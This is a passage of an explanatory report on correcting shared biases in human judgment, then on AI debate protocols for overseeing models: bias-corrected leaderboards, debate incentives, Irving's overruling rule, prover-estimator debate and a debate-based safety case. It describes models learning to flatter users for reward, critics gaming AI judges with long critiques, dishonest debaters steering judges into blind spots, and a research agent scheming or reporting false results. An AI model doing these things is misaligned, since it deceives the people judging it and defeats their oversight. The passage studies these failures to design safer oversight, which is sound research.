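But suppose both sides rate a note 0.2 too high because it sounds authoritative. The formula adds the full 0.2 to i(note), the score that decides publication, and leaves the note's position unchanged. The original algorithm may even strengthen this shared bias, because it runs a second time after removing raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66 percent of its provisional verdicts. Like the Dawid-Skene method, this favours people who agree with the consensus. Bridging can also fail to reward true notes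 that one side refuses to accept. *Community Notes* (2025) points out that bridging favours topics on which users can agree and may neglect claims that are contentious but verifiable.

The algorithm also has to represent a division before it can detect agreement across it. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second line, independent of left and right, improved its predictions. They interpret this line as trust in institutions. Among notes that had many ratings and barely divided people politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that divided people least along the second line, but only 11.7 percent of those that divided them most. Adding the second line would not by itself get the most divisive notes published, because their i(note) is low in both versions of the model, and some of them may be unhelpful.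 But a model with one line represents them only as unpopular and loses the information that one group supports them.

### Subtracting a bias that has a name

LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, dealt with its voters' liking for long and heavily formatted answers more directly. Chatbot Arena ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' choices between two answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding four features of style to the formula:

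P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄))).

Here s is a model's strength, and each z is the difference between the two answers in length, headings, bold text or lists. The regression estimates the models' strengths together with how much each of these differences sways voters (the g terms). It can separate these effects from the models' strengths because the same model writes the longer answer in some comparisons and the shorter one in others.

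Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the other three features. Correcting for all four moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. Unlike the surprisingly popular rule, this correction works even if every voter has the bias and nobody is aware of it, as long as the answers vary in length.

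Correcting for a bias requires someone to think of it and measure it. LMSYS's first correction left out tone. When Arena later added tone and emoji to the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 dropped in the ranking, and the more neutral Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had been beating neutral ones 64 percent of the time. The correction can also remove too much. LMSYS notes that step-by-step reasoning can make an answer both longer and better, so correcting for length can remove some of the credit for quality. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to separate the two effects.

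### Discussion before averaging

Apart from step-by-step tests of the raters, all of these methods work on verdicts that people have already given. People could also exchange arguments before their verdicts are combined. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, asked 5,180 people at a live event general-knowledge questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then discussed questions in groups of five and agreed on an answer. The average of the groups' answers was much more accurate than the average of the initial individual answers. Even the average of just four group answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones.

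The Zurich students studied by Lorenz and colleagues saw only one another's numbers, and their collective accuracy hardly improved. In the groups of five, someone who knew a good way to estimate the height of a tower could explain it to the others. The groups also worked separately, so one group's mistake did not spread to the rest, and averaging across groups could still reduce its effect.

Discussion might therefore help with a bias that most reviewers share, provided a few do not. Suppose one reviewer in five notices that the long explanation blames the wrong line of code. If a large panel votes without talking, the wrong explanation wins by four to one. If the reviewers first meet in random groups of five, 67 percent of the groups will include at least one person who noticed the error. If that person always convinces the others, most groups will choose the correct explanation. But if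 each group goes along with its majority, only 6 percent of groups will choose it, which is worse than asking one reviewer at random. The outcome depends on whether anyone in the group can offer a good argument against the long explanation, and on whether the reviewers who believed it can recognise that the argument is good.

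## When a model gains by telling a judge about the judge's bias

During training, a model that can predict where a judge goes wrong may be in the best position to point out the judge's mistakes. Whether it reports them depends on how doing so affects its reward.

Suppose a user asks the software company's assistant why a program keeps crashing, and suspects the database. The database is fine, but the user has mistyped a variable name. The user then judges the answer. (All figures in this example are invented.) The user accepts a flattering wrong answer, which blames the database, 70 percent of the time. The user accepts the right answer only 60 percent of the time, because it blames the user's own mistake.

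Training might reward a single model for getting its answers accepted. The model could give the right answer and add that people tend to resist this kind of news. If that remark raises acceptance from 60 to 65 percent, blaming the database is still accepted more often, and adding the remark to that answer could only lower its acceptance. The model therefore learns to flatter and not mention the bias. If the remark raised acceptance to 75 percent, the model would learn to include it, but it would have the same incentive to add it to any unwelcome answer, right or wrong. A single model gains by mentioning a bias only when the bias works against its own answer, and training steers it towards answers that the bias favours.

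A second model, a critic, can argue against the answer and earn the reverse reward. If the judge accepts the answer with probability p, the first model earns p and the critic earns 1 − p. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used this rule with an AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Pointing out a bias helps the critic if the bias favours the answer, and helps the first model if the bias counts against it. In the formal model in Kovařík and Carey's *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), any shift in the judge's belief helps one debater and hurts the other, unless neither has anything at stake. So if naming a bias would change the verdict, one of the two models has a reason to name it, even if neither cares about the truth.

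### Debate and its premise

Training two models against each other in this way goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). The paper proposes that two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one model gains, the other loses. Neither model has to defend a falsehood, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one.

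Their example is a debate about where to go on holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The Alaska model objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The Bali model replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after the passport objection would have chosen Alaska. The debate never covers beaches or prices. But if both models are strong, each has chosen the argument most likely to win, so the result is also evidence about the arguments they left out.

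The proposal rests on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call an empirical matter. If it is true, they expect both models to do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They also prove that, with perfect play, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that would take the judge far too long to solve alone. But the judge in the proof is chosen to suit each problem and checks the final step without error. The theorem therefore covers judges who lack time or knowledge, but gives little reason to trust judges who misread the evidence.

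A small experiment in the same paper used images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, could see only six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 percent of the time when the debaters chose them and the dishonest debater had to commit to a digit in advance.

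Debate corrected most of the judge's errors, and those that remained followed a pattern. The judge's mistakes were fairly scattered when it saw random pixels, but most of the successful lies in debate passed off other digits as 8s or 9s. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater could not disprove an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

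### When the right answer earns more

Suppose the critic tells the user that the database log shows no errors and that line 12 contains a misspelled variable. This true objection lowers acceptance of the flattering answer from 70 to 40 percent. The critic also earns reward for attacking the right answer, but to do that it has to make a false objection, perhaps that the programming language ignores such misspellings. This lowers acceptance of the right answer from 60 to 45 percent.

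| | Flattering wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 70% | 60% |
| Spurious objection costs 15 points | 40% | 45% |
| Spurious objection costs 30 points | 40% | 30% |

In the middle row, the right answer earns more, so training now favours it. To find the general condition, let w and c be the acceptance rates of the wrong and the correct answer without a critic. Let t be the number of points that the true objection takes off the wrong answer, and s the number that the spurious one takes off the correct answer. The correct answer earns more if c − s > w − t, which we can rearrange as

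t − s > w − c.

A true objection overcomes the bias only if its extra effect, compared with a spurious objection, is larger than the advantage the bias gives the wrong answer. Here the extra effect is 15 points and the advantage is 10. In the bottom row, spurious objections work as well as true ones, so the user rejects more correct answers as well as more flattering ones, and the flattering answer keeps its 10-point lead.

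Debate can also make matters worse. A user who enjoys hearing that the database is at fault may dislike the true objection for the same reason. If the true objection lowers the flattering answer's acceptance rate by only 10 points, while the spurious objection lowers the other answer's by 30, the rates become 60 and 30 percent, and the flattering answer's lead grows from 10 points to 30.

In a full debate the first model can reply, so t and s should measure what remains of each objection after the best reply. The premise about refuting lies matters here because a model that gave the right answer can suggest correcting the spelling and running the program again, whereas a model that blamed the database has to invent another falsehood, which the critic can also attack. But refuting a lie may take much longer than telling it. Kovařík and Carey construct questions on which one misleading argument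 takes several rounds to refute, so a dishonest debater can stall until the judge runs out of patience.

The condition also has to hold for the most effective spurious objection that training can find, because the critic earns reward for any objection that works. Suppose the critic tries twenty spurious objections, of which nineteen take 5 points off the right answer and one takes off 30. Their average effect is about 6 points, well below the 20 at which the right answer would lose its lead. A developer who tested the user on a typical spurious objection would be reassured, but the critic would learn to use the one that takes off 30. Training also finds better true objections, and it leads the first model to wrong answers whose flaws are hard to explain. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the AI judge overrated, until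 the researchers limited the length.

True arguments are probably not generally more persuasive than false ones. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. Nearly all the theories were false. In their first study, with 1,092 participants, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The two effects did not differ significantly.

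The chatbot had no opponent in these conversations. When a second chatbot later rebutted the false claims, belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. This is encouraging for debate, but the participants also learned that the first chatbot had misled them, and a judge in a debate would not know that for certain. Costello and colleagues also did not test whether a false "correction" could undo a true argument just as well.

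Discouraging lies should help. According to *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the original debate proposal had judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. Costello and colleagues found that instructing a chatbot to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories and left it roughly as effective at debunking them. In training, though, an instruction competes with the reward, and a penalty works only if the judge can recognise the lie. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both were honest, but without a prior definition of honesty, the two could collude on a consistent set of lies.

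### What the judge has to supply

t is large only if the judge recognises the bias when the critic points it out. *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (Petty, Wegener and White, 1998) argues that people correct a bias only if they are willing and able to look for one, find a possible source, have some idea of its direction and size, and are willing and able to adjust for it. A critic can supply the source and an estimate of the size, but not the judge's willingness to look for the bias or adjust for it.

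The judge also has to change its verdict, and it may not do so even when it sees the problem. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 choose between correct answers and wrong ones embellished with made-up citations. It was right 78.8 percent of the time with ordinary instructions and 90.6 percent when the instructions warned it about this bias. In another condition, the model first gave a verdict, then checked it for bias and reconsidered. This fixed only 28 of its 106 original mistakes, while the advance warning fixed 62. Typically, the model identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still labeled its verdict unbiased. A critic in a debate may have an advantage because it speaks before the verdict.

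People respond unpredictably to warnings about bias. In some of the studies covered by a 1994 review by the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke, quoted on the economics blog Econlib (2010), making people aware of a bias removed it. In others, people corrected too little, too much or not at all.

To keep s small, the judge must respond less to false accusations of bias. Petty and colleagues gave students a speech in favour of compulsory final exams, by a speaker who had either praised or insulted their university. In their first experiment, a warning not to let the speaker influence them removed the likable speaker's advantage. In the second, some students had good reason to read closely, and without a warning, whether they liked the speaker made almost no difference to their opinions. When warned, these students corrected anyway, and the disliked speaker became more persuasive.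 The second experiment had only 56 participants in eight groups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that people correct for the bias they think they have, and a critic could exploit this by accusing an unbiased judge of bias.

Yin and colleagues' results can't show how well AI judges resist false accusations. In their tests, the made-up citations always appeared in the wrong answer, so a judge that became suspicious of every citation would have scored very well, even though it might also have rejected correct answers with genuine citations.

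Even a true accusation of bias can mislead if it exaggerates. The critic gains by making the bias sound as large as the judge will believe, and the other model gains by making it sound small. A specific claim that the judge can check, such as that line 12 contains a misspelling, is harder to exaggerate or play down than a general remark about flattery. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) similarly recommends rewarding critics for checks that could prove them wrong rather than for generic disagreement.

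### Why the question needs experiments with people

No theorem about debate can determine the condition's four acceptance rates or effects for real people. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* made this case in 2019. Irving and Askell suspect that debate corrects a judge's biases above some threshold of ability and amplifies them below it, though they call this only an intuition and warn that the threshold could differ from question to question. In the crash example, debate starts to reduce the flattering answer's lead once true objections work better than spurious ones, but removes the lead only once the difference exceeds 10 points. For many judges, debate could reduce the lead without removing it.

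Language models in 2019 could not debate well, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judge, on questions where the experimenters know the answer. One debater would argue for the truth and the other would lie. Choosing debaters at random could give a falsely reassuring result, because honest people may win only against inexperienced liars. The experiment has to test whether honesty is the winning strategy, so the debaters need training first, though a better liar might still exist.

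They also suggested adding a debate to the résumé study that varied applicants' names. An argument that used an applicant's name against them might sound so plainly racist that some judges would set their prejudice aside. The experiment would directly test whether exposing a bias changes verdicts.

In one of the researchers' own informal trials, a debate about theoretical computer science, the lay judge chose the liar after misunderstanding the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking and never corrected the misunderstanding. In the next debate, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout.

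In 2025 it was still unclear whether people are good enough judges, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* called for experiments to find out. Later experiments with human and AI judges have had mixed results.

### Judges whom argument cannot reach

Refuting a lie in a debate means convincing the judge that it is a lie. The premise that refuting a lie is easier than lying therefore seems to assume that every judge can be argued out of an error. If a true objection has no effect on a judge, t is zero and the condition fails for any bias that favours the wrong answer, however good the critic is.

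Irving and colleagues raised this worry themselves. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If one model opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may need premises that both models accept but the judge doesn't in order to rebut it. Kovařík and Carey also allow that some debates may be so biased that no number of honest arguments would convince the judge.

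An accident in the study by Petty and colleagues suggests how this can happen. The speaker had worked at the University of Michigan, whose football team beat the students' previously undefeated team partway through the second experiment. Students who took part after the game made less effort to set aside their feelings about the speaker, and the warning no longer affected their opinions.

Most of the formal results in debate's favour concern a different kind of judge. In the simplest model that Kovařík and Carey study, the judge draws the correct conclusion from each revealed fact and goes wrong only because some facts are missing. Either debater can then secure the right verdict by revealing all the relevant facts, if there are enough rounds. In economics, *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a similar problem, in which someone must decide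 based on what interested parties tell them. It found that competition between the parties is not generally enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated, but that sufficiently opposed interests can make up for this. Debate provides the opposed interests, but the result also assumes that the parties supply verifiable information, and verification helps little if the judge won't accept what it shows.

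One reply is to find or create better judges. Irving and colleagues suggest taking majority votes, giving more weight to people who judge well, and improving instructions and training. They cite research in which tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted who was prone to belief bias. A majority vote helps only if most judges are open to the argument. Selection and training are more promising because they could increase t, but someone has to check that the chosen judges don't share a different blind spot.

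Another reply is that debate doesn't have to resolve every question. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* asks judges for probabilities so they can express low confidence when a debate hasn't helped. A judge who says 50 percent gives the flattering answer no advantage. Irving and Askell would go further and keep AI systems from answering kinds of questions that people judge badly. Both ideas work for judges who know they can't judge a question well. A judge with a stubborn bias is more likely to be confident, so developers would have to find the bias another way, such as by testing the judge on similar questions with known answers.

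The models could also hold a second debate about whether the first was fair, but Kovařík and Carey point out that fairness may be harder to judge than the original question. For errors that no argument corrects, researchers have designed protocols meant to reach the right outcome even though the judge is still mistaken.

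## Debate protocols designed to tolerate errors nobody has located

A debate can reduce a hard question to a much smaller one. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) explain that the two models typically narrow their disagreement to smaller and smaller parts of the argument, and a person judges only the last part. Suppose an argument that a large program is safe divides into ten claims, each of those into ten more, and so on for six levels. The argument rests on a million small questions, far too many for people to answer. But if the critic has to pick one claim to dispute at each level, a person answers only one question.

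The drawback is that the debate's outcome depends entirely on this one answer. If people are wrong about 1 percent of the million questions, a dishonest critic can attack a sound argument at any of 10,000 points, and a dishonest claimant can build a false argument around a step that people wrongly accept. In 2019, Kovařík and Carey left open whether debate would become only gradually less reliable when a judge departs from the ideal at some steps.

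Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, addresses this problem in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He treats the full argument as a computation that can use people's answers to questions. Running all of it would give a safe answer but take too many steps, so debate is meant to reach the same answer while skipping most of them. To overcome systematic errors as well as random ones, the computation would have to find different questions that establish the same fact in another way, which Irving thinks is a demanding requirement. He instead starts with a procedure that would be safe if people made no errors, or only random ones, and adds a rule that protects it against a limited number of systematic errors.

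### Letting the critic overrule people

The rule depends on an assumption about how often people are wrong:

P(people are wrong about x) ≤ e, for a question x drawn from the distribution μ.

Here μ describes how often each question comes up, and e is a small fraction such as 2 percent. Nobody has to know which questions people get wrong. Irving leaves it to other methods to handle errors that have been located.

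One model, Alice, argues that a claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob chooses a set of questions R, which may be any set that satisfies

P(x is in R) ≤ e.

Whenever the debate reaches a question in R, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. He doesn't have to show that the person was mistaken.

Giving even a dishonest critic this much power makes Alice's victories trustworthy. If she wins against the best possible Bob, no set of overruled answers within the limit would have defeated her. If the assumption holds, the questions people really get wrong form one such set, so Bob could have corrected exactly those answers and Alice would still have won. Her claim therefore follows from the correct answers, even though nobody has found the errors or persuaded anyone to change their mind.

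Irving concludes that if Alice and Bob both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument survives errors on any fraction e of the questions. He is less sure about realistic models, because Bob could then overrule a set of questions only if he could describe it efficiently. Bob could briefly describe a habit of trusting long explanations, but he may not be able to do the same for a scattering of unrelated misconceptions.

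### One support or several

The software company's assistant claims that a misspelled variable on line 12 causes the crash. Suppose people can be asked 100 equally common questions and e is 2 percent, so Bob may overrule the answers to any two. If the claim rests on a single human answer, Bob overrules it and wins, even if the answer was right.

Alice now has three pieces of evidence, each enough by itself. The crash report names the misspelled variable, no other line defines it, and correcting the spelling stops the crash. Bob can remove two of these, but the third still establishes the claim.

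Human errors also use up supports. In the table, an error means people reject a real support for a true claim or accept a bogus support for a false one.

| Claim | Possible supports | Human errors | Supports people accept | Left after Bob overrules two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Alice loses |
| True | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | Alice wins |
| True | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Alice loses |
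| True | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Alice wins |
| False | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | Alice loses |
| False | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | Alice wins |

A false claim succeeds only in the last row, where people make three errors, which breaks the assumption. This protection also makes some true claims fail. If Bob can overrule b answers and people make at most b errors, a true claim needs 2b + 1 supports to be certain of winning.

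Dividing an argument into more steps does not provide this kind of support. If a conclusion needs ten steps and each rests on one human answer, Bob can defeat the conclusion by overruling any one of those answers. Three separate supports for every step would protect the conclusion against two overrulings, as long as people made no errors of their own.

The rule also doesn't require people's errors to be independent. A false belief about how the programming language handles empty values might lead people to answer every question on that subject wrongly. Alice still can't win with a false claim, as long as people answer no more than 2 percent of all questions wrongly. A shared bias that affects many questions therefore requires a large e, which makes true claims harder to establish.

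### Two percent of which questions?

Irving points out that the protocol is misleading until someone specifies μ. It could be the natural distribution of questions people receive, or the distribution induced by debate, where trained debaters influence which questions people are asked. The two may be very different, because a debater who can predict which questions people get wrong has a reason to steer towards them.

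Suppose people are wrong about two of the 100 questions, both concerning empty values, and after training these two make up half of the questions that reach a person in debates. People would then be right about 98 of the 100 questions but only half of those they judge in debates.

If the 2 percent limit is measured over the questions asked in debates, Bob can't overrule either wrong answer, because each accounts for about a quarter of those questions, and Alice can win with a false claim. If the limit is measured over ordinary questions, Bob can overrule both answers, and her false claim fails. But overruling answers to questions that people rarely encounter then uses almost none of his allowance, so he can also defeat true claims that depend on unusual questions. That would be a serious limitation in research, where many questions are new.

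Developers can observe the induced distribution in the behaviour of the trained debaters, but they may not know the natural one. With either distribution, the limit on human error is still an assumption. Irving warns that safety requires more than people rarely being wrong about natural questions.

A debater might also change how people answer a question. RogerDearnaley, commenting on Irving's post, objects that human error depends on whether someone is tired, rushed or being manipulated, and that manipulation can produce very predictable errors. The assumption would then have to hold for the answers people give under the pressure of a debate, which a test of the same questions in calmer conditions would not measure.

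### A snapshot of the critic

To enforce the limit, the developer has to know which answers Bob would overrule. Bob can't simply write out a list, since the number of possible questions is too large. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, called Cliff, and use him to decide:

1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The developer takes a snapshot of Bob, which becomes Cliff.
3. The developer draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff whether he would overrule the human answer to each.
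4. If Cliff doesn't overrule too often, Alice and Bob debate. Bob may replace a human answer only where Cliff says he would overrule it.

The developer restores Cliff to the same saved state before each question, so he can't count his overrulings or adapt to earlier questions. If the limit is 2 percent and Cliff overrules on 60 of 1,000 sample questions, his overall rate is almost certainly above the limit. Alice and Bob both continue from a point after the snapshot, so they can predict what Cliff will do, and Alice can use that prediction to choose her argument.

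Cliff must work out a good strategy before the debate begins, which is difficult because he has to anticipate which human answers Alice will rely on in an argument she has not yet made. It might be possible to build Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but Irving did not know how. Different branches of an argument can depend on the same human question, so the developer can't simply give each branch its own share of the overrulings.

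### Wei Dai's objections

In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone would decide what e should be. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could verify, but many important questions have no known answers to check people's answers against.

Irving replied that there are roughly two options. In some cases, teams with more expertise and more time can give more accurate answers, which provides some information about e if μ is known. This would find the errors that people make because they are rushed or inexperienced, but would miss any that the experts share. The other option is for developers to raise e until the protocol begins to stall on some useful task, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as the task allows, which may be less than people's actual error rate requires.

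Dai also asked which claims have an argument that survives so many errors, and offered a pessimistic analogy in which an oracle replaces the people. The oracle can determine whether any given computer program eventually stops, which no program can do in every case. Alice claims that a particular program stops, and μ gives every program equal weight. The oracle's answers relevant to her claim cover only a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can overrule all of them, and Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle.

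Irving's reply did not address the analogy. Dai noted that it assumes Bob chooses what to overrule after seeing the question under debate, and asked whether that was right. That assumption holds in the snapshot version, because the debate starts with the question and the developer takes the snapshot afterwards.

The crash example has the same problem when the number of questions grows. With 100,000 equally common questions instead of 100, a 2 percent limit lets Bob overrule 2,000 answers. No explanation of a crash has more than 2,000 separate supports, so Alice could never win.

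A developer could avoid this by measuring the 2 percent only among questions relevant to the claim under debate. But that requires the much stronger assumption that, for every claim, people are rarely wrong about the relevant questions. People could be right about 98 percent of programming questions and still be wrong about nearly everything to do with empty values, in which case the assumption would fail for crashes caused by empty values.

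If Bob had to choose before he knew the claim, he would have to spread his 2,000 overrulings across many possible claims, and more true claims would survive. But the protection would be weaker, because Bob might not cover the errors that matter for a particular false claim. It might hold for most claims but not for every claim Alice could make.

### Judge hacking and diverse juries

A year after Irving's post, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata called for solutions to this problem in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). They argue that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win and that a diverse jury might reduce the risk, according to the summary by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

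A jury could help by reducing the number of questions on which the human verdict is wrong. Suppose each of three jurors consistently gets three of the 100 questions wrong. If no two jurors are wrong about the same question, the majority is always right. If two of them share one mistake, the majority is wrong on that question. If all three make the same three mistakes, so does the majority, as Voudouris, Witte and Akata also predict.

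They also argue that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, not only typical ones. A jury whose members share a mistake on one question in 100 would do extremely well on an ordinary test, but a model that could steer every debate to that question would win every time. Even one such question can be enough for the model to win, though a more diverse jury leaves fewer of them and may make them harder to reach.

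The case for juries is still partly theoretical. Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how to use jurors' confidence, what kind of diversity helps, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to combine people with AI judges. Carro and colleagues provide early experimental evidence on these questions, but their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for claims the judges would get wrong.

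### Flaws that neither model can find

Even if people answered every question correctly, debate would still be vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater has enough computing power to find. Alice might claim that a program is secure because each of its 1,000 parts is secure. Bob knows that about one part in a thousand in programs like this has a hole, but neither debater can tell which parts have one. Earlier forms of debate required Bob to point to a particular flaw, so a dishonest debater could use such arguments to force a draw, as Buhl and colleagues explain.

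Prover-estimator debate, which Irving and two colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the critic reject a claim without locating an error in it. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then chooses where to continue the debate. In the example, Bob can give each part a 99.9 percent chance of being secure. If the parts are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are secure is only 37 percent, so he can reject Alice's conclusion. To overturn his rejection, she would have to know which of his estimates is wrong, but neither of them can find the holes.

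The theorems behind the protocol show that, when both models play their best strategies, the prover's claims are correct most of the time. The theorems apply only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of subclaims do not greatly change the conclusion. The argument about the 1,000 parts is not stable, because raising Bob's estimate for each part from 99.9 to 99.99 percent would raise the chance that the whole program is secure from 37 to 90 percent.

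Several independent supports make an argument stable, just as they protect it from Bob's overrulings in Irving's protocol. If any one of three supports is enough and each has a 90 percent chance of being right, the conclusion has a 99.9 percent chance of being right. Lowering the chance for each support to 89 percent only reduces the conclusion's chance to about 99.87 percent.

UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* agenda lists further requirements. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The prover must estimate probabilities accurately to know where to continue the debate. Most real arguments also contain an unstable step, such as interpreting the original question, where one mistake would invalidate everything that follows. The theorems assume that everyone knows where these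 steps are, which UK AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

It is also unclear what happens outside these conditions. Buhl and colleagues expect the protocol to return no answer when an argument is unstable, which would make the protocol less useful but not unsafe. UK AISI warns that the current theorems offer no guarantee for problems with no perfect answer, so the debate could output anything.

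None of this corrects people's answers to the smallest questions. If everyone wrongly believes that the programming language treats an empty value as zero, an estimator trained on their verdicts can learn to give that belief a high probability. Citing Irving's post, UK AISI lists as an open problem whether the estimator could block questions that exploit a systematic human bias. Prover-estimator debate and the overruling rule therefore address different weaknesses, and nobody has combined them into one protocol with a proof.

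### Evidence that can fail together

Both protocols favour claims with several supports, so they need a way to check whether the supports are independent. If the three supports in the last example always succeed or fail together, the conclusion has a 90 percent chance of being right instead of 99.9 percent. In Irving's protocol, three versions of one piece of evidence could be mistaken for three supports. Limiting the number of wrong human answers would not prevent this, because every answer could be correct.

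*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how this could happen when AI agents study whether the next, more capable model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues its own goal. The agents write ten papers, each providing evidence that the model is not scheming, but all ten share an assumption about how AI agents behave. Suppose the initial probability of scheming is 50 percent, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. Ten independent results would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 percent. But if there is still a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, which would make the papers worthless, the probability is about 5 percent. This is roughly fifty times higher, even though no individual result is wrong.

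Such dependence can arise because the agents share training data, the reviewers share biases, or the papers use the same methods. A new discovery can also undermine many papers at once. Checking papers in pairs is not enough to rule out dependence, because a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two are correlated.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that debate offers little help because it normally breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose conclusion follows if every part is true. But in a safety assessment, each part yields a probability, and the overall result depends on how the uncertainties are related.

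An agent could select a few key papers for people to assess, but people would then have to trust its selection. Another suggestion is for an agent to produce a small set of new results that captures what a large body of research found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from this set alone, and the score would depend on how well it did. People would have fewer dependencies to check, though an assumption shared by all the original research could carry over into the new set. UK AISI also asks whether debate could settle questions about independence. People would have to judge some of those questions, and could share a bias about them too.

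### What the safety case assumes about people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four steps: training has brought the agent close to the best possible strategy in debate, an agent playing that strategy makes few mistakes, continued training keeps mistakes few during use, and those that remain can't cause unacceptable harm.

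The second step relies on what the safety case calls good human input, meaning that people, or models that simulate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them. This is close to Irving's assumption and raises the same problem about which questions count. If debaters can steer the debate towards questions in people's blind spots, an agent could debate perfectly by the rules of the game and still be wrong far more often than the safety case allows.

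Systematic error also affects the last two steps. Continued training is supposed to eliminate all the agent's harmful actions except those that debate fails to catch. If the human judges share a bias, they will keep missing the actions it hides, however long training continues. A system can also tolerate a small number of mistakes more easily if they are scattered than if they all favour the same false conclusion. The proposed setting limits the damage by keeping the research agent in an offline data centre that the company regularly resets, but the agent's reports can still carry false results out.

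Buhl and colleagues rely less on human judgement by excluding questions of value and keeping to research questions on which they expect people to be less systematically biased. Even so, they do not think developers can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind. Three of the safety case's four authors later co-wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, which is more pessimistic about research questions. It argues that dividing these questions into smaller ones does not remove the need for judgement. For example, someone may still have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed test model reveals about the next real model. According to the paper, it is still unknown whether such questions are easier to judge than the original.

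## Experiments on whether AI debate corrects biased human judges

A safety case based on debate needs human judges who usually choose the right answer after hearing both sides. Researchers can test whether judges do so by using questions whose answers the researchers know. Since 2025, four teams have run such tests with judges who held mistaken beliefs, had reason to trust one side, or faced rhetoric designed to sway them.

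### Two advocates or one

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer the experimenters assign, and that answer is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary feedback, where the evaluator hears only from the model being evaluated.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with consultancy on claims about COVID-19. From 650 candidates they recruited 34 people with mainstream views of the pandemic and 34 sceptics. The claims came from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Each judge gave a first verdict, spent three rounds questioning either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and then gave a final verdict. The models had reference sources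 to cite. Each format had 448 sessions.

| Judges' views | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

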